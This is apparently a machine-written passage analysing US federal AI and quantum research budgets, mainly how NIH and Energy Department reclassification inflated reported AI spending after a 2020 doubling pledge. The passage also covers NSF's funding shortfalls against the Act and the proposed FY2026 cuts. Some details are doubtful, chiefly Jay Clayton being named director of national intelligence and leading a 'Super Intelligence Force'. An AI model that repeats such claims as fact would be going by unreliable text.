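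The National Science and Technology Council, which Kratsios chairs, published the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) in May 2026. Its title and list of abbreviations omit the National AI Initiative Office, which appeared in the previous edition. The supplement still serves as the Act's yearly report to Congress, but it refers readers to NSF's website instead of including a table of institute budgets. NITRD said in 2021 that the Act specified this breakdown. Without it, it is harder for Congress to see what the institutes cost.

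It is unclear whether the office still operates. When the House committee explained the Act in January 2026, it named OSTP as the initiative's coordinator and did not mention the office, which the Act had created. The most prominent AI job at the White House now belongs to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in the fall of 2026 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The office had already disappeared from the supplement in May, so Trump's September 2026 order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" can't explain its absence. Most likely OSTP has absorbed whatever remained of its work.

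## What was spent after the pledge

To keep the AI part of the pledge, the government had to spend $1.947 billion on nondefense AI research in FY2022, twice what Trump had requested for FY2020. The table shows nondefense spending in millions of dollars, excluding pandemic relief and other supplemental funding.

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118 | 1,426.0 |
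| 2021 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | 1,753.7 |
| 2022 | 1,670.2 | 1,728.2 | |

The FY2020 request and enacted figures come from OSTP, which published them in August 2020. NITRD reported the FY2020 actual figure and most of the request and enacted figures for FY2021 and FY2022. The FY2021 actual and FY2022 enacted figures come from the National Science and Technology Council.

The last cell is empty because the scope of the official reports changed. In November 2022 the National Science and Technology Council added the Defense Department's core AI research to the count and announced that future comparisons would include defense. A year later, NITRD reported actual AI spending of $2,914.1 million for FY2022, including defense.

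The nondefense part has to be estimated. Defense agencies expected to spend $822.1 million on AI research that year, with $456.7 million at DARPA and $365.4 million in the rest of the Defense Department. Subtracting that from the government's total leaves about $2.09 billion. This estimate could be off by a good deal because it subtracts an expected amount from an actual total. But nondefense spending would have missed the target only if defense spending had exceeded $967 million, and it was about $656 million in FY2021 and $651 million in FY2023, according to NITRD (2024). The government therefore almost certainly reached the target.

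Whether spending doubled in a more meaningful sense depends on the baseline.

| FY2020 baseline | FY2022 enacted | FY2022 actual (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Request, $973.5 million | 1.78 times | 2.15 times |
| Enacted, $1,118 million | 1.55 times | 1.87 times |
| Actual, $1,426.0 million | 1.21 times | 1.47 times |

The White House used the first baseline, and its claim was correct by that measure. The last row is a better test of growth, because agencies were already spending $1.426 billion in the year of the pledge. That means 46 percent of the promised increase was already in a budget that predated the pledge. Spending then grew by roughly half in two years, which would still be fast if the whole increase were new research.

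### How much of the growth is recounting

Much of the reported AI research spending is crosscut. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the clearest example, because most of what it counts as AI research is crosscut. It reported no crosscut in the FY2020 request, but by FY2023 it reported $775 million, more than all of NSF's AI research.

NIH's largest crosscut category is research on managing and analyzing large data sets. The table compares actual spending in that category with the part that NIH counted as AI. The figures come from four yearly supplements, the most recent of which is NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026).

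| Supplement published | Spending year | Data research | Counted as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | FY2020 | $626.3 million | $60.1 million | 9.6% |
| November 2022 | FY2021 | $771.4 million | $137.3 million | 17.8% |
| November 2024 | FY2023 | $1,332.5 million | $406.4 million | 30.5% |
| May 2026 | FY2024 | $1,328.4 million | $535.2 million | 40.3% |

Between FY2023 and FY2024, NIH's data research budget fell slightly, while the AI part of it grew by 32 percent. Within each supplement, AI's share of that budget is identical for all three years covered, whether the money was spent, enacted or only requested. NIH almost certainly estimates one percentage for each supplement and multiplies its budgets by it, so the AI total can jump whenever the percentage changes.

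FY2021 shows how large the effect can be. The figure for NIH's AI research that year was $333.6 million in December 2021, after the year had ended, and $525.3 million eleven months later. That is an increase of 57 percent, while the figure for all NIH computing research rose only 8 percent. The government's actual AI spending in FY2021 exceeded the enacted estimate, and NIH accounts for 87 percent of the difference.

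The higher percentages may well be more accurate. Biomedical researchers took up machine learning quickly in these years, and it is reasonable to count a project that switches to AI methods as AI research. But the White House had promised extra money, and such a switch doesn't require any.

Excluding NIH, nondefense AI spending rose 7 percent, from $1,101.6 million in FY2020 to an enacted $1,179.8 million in FY2022. If NIH had kept counting the same fraction of its computing research as AI that it did in FY2020, its enacted figure for FY2022 would have been about $175 million lower. Subtracting that from the estimate of $2.09 billion gives $1.92 billion, just under the pledge's target. The uncertainty about defense spending is larger than that shortfall, so it isn't possible to say whether the government would have reached the target without NIH's recount.

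The Agriculture Department had a similar effect at the start, because it reported $128.9 million for FY2020 against a baseline of about $4 million. Together with NIH, it accounts for more than half of the difference between the FY2020 request and actual spending.

Outside assessments mostly rely on NITRD's numbers, so they have the same problems. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, a widely cited annual review, reported that nondefense AI research spending had more than tripled between FY2018 and FY2022. That appears to compare $560.3 million of core AI in FY2018 with an FY2022 total that also includes the crosscut. Core AI alone nearly doubled over those four years, to $1,073.7 million. Core AI has been reclassified too, but it is probably the better guide, since an agency has to decide that AI is the main purpose of the work to count it as core.

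### NSF and the sums in the Act

NSF was supposed to supply the largest part of the increase. The White House requested more than $830 million for NSF's AI research in FY2021. After Congress voted, the foundation expected to spend $582.0 million, slightly less than the year before. It eventually reported $673.6 million, about a fifth below the request. The enacted figure for FY2022 was $653.8 million, or 1.34 times NSF's share of the pledge's baseline. NSF accounted for half of that baseline and fell well short of doubling, and NIH and Agriculture made up much of the difference.

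The National AI Initiative Act authorized even higher sums for the foundation. The table compares the authorized amounts with what three agencies reported, in millions of dollars. The Energy Department's figures leave out its nuclear security agency.

| | FY2021 authorized | FY2021 actual | FY2023 authorized | FY2023 actual | FY2025 authorized | FY2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 868.0 | 673.6 | 957.0 | 773.0 | 1,055.1 | 890.1 |
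| NIST | 64.0 | 32.1 | 77.4 | 35.0 | 93.7 | 55.5 |
| Energy | 200.0 | 209.3 | 229.0 | 178.6 | 262.2 | 560.2 |

NSF stayed 16 to 22 percent below its authorization in these years. Part of the gap arises because the Act's sum also covers education, while NSF leaves its AI education programs out of this count. Adding the $73.6 million it requested for them in FY2022 would narrow the gap but not close it.

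NIST did worst, receiving about half of what the Act authorized, or somewhat more by FY2025, even though Congress had told it to write the risk framework.

The Energy Department ended up far above its authorization, but its figures have the same weakness as NIH's. Its AI research for FY2024 was listed at $183.3 million in November 2024, after that year had ended, and at $407.5 million in the May 2026 supplement. A supplemental appropriation can't explain the difference, since the department reported almost none for AI. Most of the apparent growth must come from a broader count.

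### Quantum research

The record on the quantum half of the pledge looks better. Doubling the $435 million baseline required $870 million in FY2022. The National Quantum Initiative's FY2023 budget supplement puts federal quantum information science research at $672 million in FY2020, $855 million in FY2021 and an enacted $918 million in FY2022. The FY2022 amount is enacted funding rather than actual spending, but it was 2.1 times the baseline and exceeded the target.

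The increase from actual FY2020 spending was 37 percent, again much less than a doubling. On the same comparison, the enacted FY2022 figure for AI was 21 percent higher.

Like the baseline, the later totals include Defense Department money, but they cover more agencies than the baseline's four. Even so, there is more reason to think the quantum growth was real, because Congress authorized a specific program in 2018 and then funded new research centers. Those actions are easier to verify than a percentage of someone else's data analysis.

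### Who deserves the credit

Neither Trump nor Biden asked Congress for the full AI increase. Trump's FY2021 request covered about half of it, and Biden's FY2022 request of $1,670.2 million was about $277 million short of the target. Congress then provided enough for agencies to plan on spending $58 million more than Biden had requested.

Congress's most important decision was probably to reject Trump's proposed cuts to NSF and NIH. If it had agreed to them, the agencies could have protected AI funding only by cutting other research even more deeply.

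Congress also made the money harder to use by not finishing the FY2022 appropriations until March 2022, more than five months into the fiscal year. Until then, agencies ran on temporary funding, which the Congressional Research Service warns can lead them to delay or cancel planned research.

Kratsios and his colleagues deserve some credit for making AI a priority that the next administration kept. They deserve more for counting federal AI research spending, because before 2019 nobody could have checked a pledge like this one. But Congress was mainly responsible for the actual increase in spending, and a good part of the reported increase came from how agency budget staff counted the money.

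Some outside experts thought the target was far too low. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended doubling nondefense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. Actual spending never came close to that path. By the broadest count, spending in FY2025 was about a tenth of the commission's goal for FY2026.

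### From 2023 to the proposed cuts

Reported spending kept growing after the pledge's deadline. The table's nondefense column is the total minus spending by the Defense Department, including DARPA. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | All AI research | Nondefense |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 actual | 3,121.9 | 2,471.0 |
| 2024 actual | 3,911.3 | 3,105.7 |
| 2025 estimate | 4,191.3 | 3,336.8 |
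| 2026 request | 2,822.9 | 2,186.8 |

The increase in FY2024 is suspicious. NITRD (2024) had put that year's enacted spending at $2,977.5 million, less than the year before, but actual spending was $934 million higher than the enacted figure. Supplemental funding, which NITRD now includes in the totals, explains less than a tenth of the difference. NIH, NSF and the Energy Department together account for about 70 percent of the difference.

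For FY2026, the first full budget since Kratsios returned to the White House, Trump requested $2.82 billion for AI research, a third less than the FY2025 estimate. The largest proposed cuts were at NIH, from $1,264.9 million to $748.2 million, and at NSF, from $890.1 million to $516.7 million. Together, these made up 65 percent of the total proposed cut. Defense AI research would have fallen by about a quarter.

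NITRD described the request as a "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven strategy" to get better results and reduce duplication. Its executive summary gave the $2.8 billion without comparing it with earlier years, although the previous edition had opened with the percentage change. The summary didn't identify any duplicated AI programs, so NITRD's explanation is hard to assess.

A simpler explanation is that the AI cuts seem to have followed from the cuts to computing research as a whole, which didn't require anyone to decide that particular AI projects were wasteful. Trump proposed cutting federal computing research by a third, and AI research would have fallen by almost the same proportion. Core AI would have been cut by less, 22 percent, but the crosscut would have lost 46 percent. At NIH, AI's share of the data research budget stayed at 40.3 percent while that budget shrank by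 39 percent.

The first Trump administration, by contrast, spared AI when it proposed cutting other computing research. Still, the nondefense part of the FY2026 request, $2.19 billion, is above the $1.947 billion that the White House promised in 2020. An administration could propose a cut of more than a third and still exceed the old target because agencies now count much more research as AI.

Congress rejected most of the reductions. Trump had asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in FY2026, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before, and kept NIH's budget roughly level. The request figures were already out of date as a guide to spending when NITRD published them in May 2026, and the supplement includes a note that they may not match final appropriations. If NSF and NIH spend the same share of their budgets on AI research as in FY2025, the amounts should end up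 much closer to that year's level than to the request.

### The Genesis Mission

In July 2026, Kratsios testified to Congress about falling science budgets and the $5 billion Genesis Mission. Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. He put the Energy Department in charge of it, and the mission uses the department's supercomputers, laboratories and data.

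Five billion dollars is more than the whole government, including defense, spent on AI research in FY2025. It is also 11 times the $448.6 million the administration requested for AI research at the Energy Department, excluding its nuclear security agency, in FY2026. The sum is too large to be an addition to that year's AI research request, so it must come from later budgets, cover several years, or include computers, facilities and existing programs that agencies file under other headings.

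The announcement alone doesn't establish that the $5 billion is new money. An executive order can't appropriate funds, and money the department moves from other research doesn't increase the total. The mission will increase federal research spending only to the extent that Congress pays for it without cutting other research.
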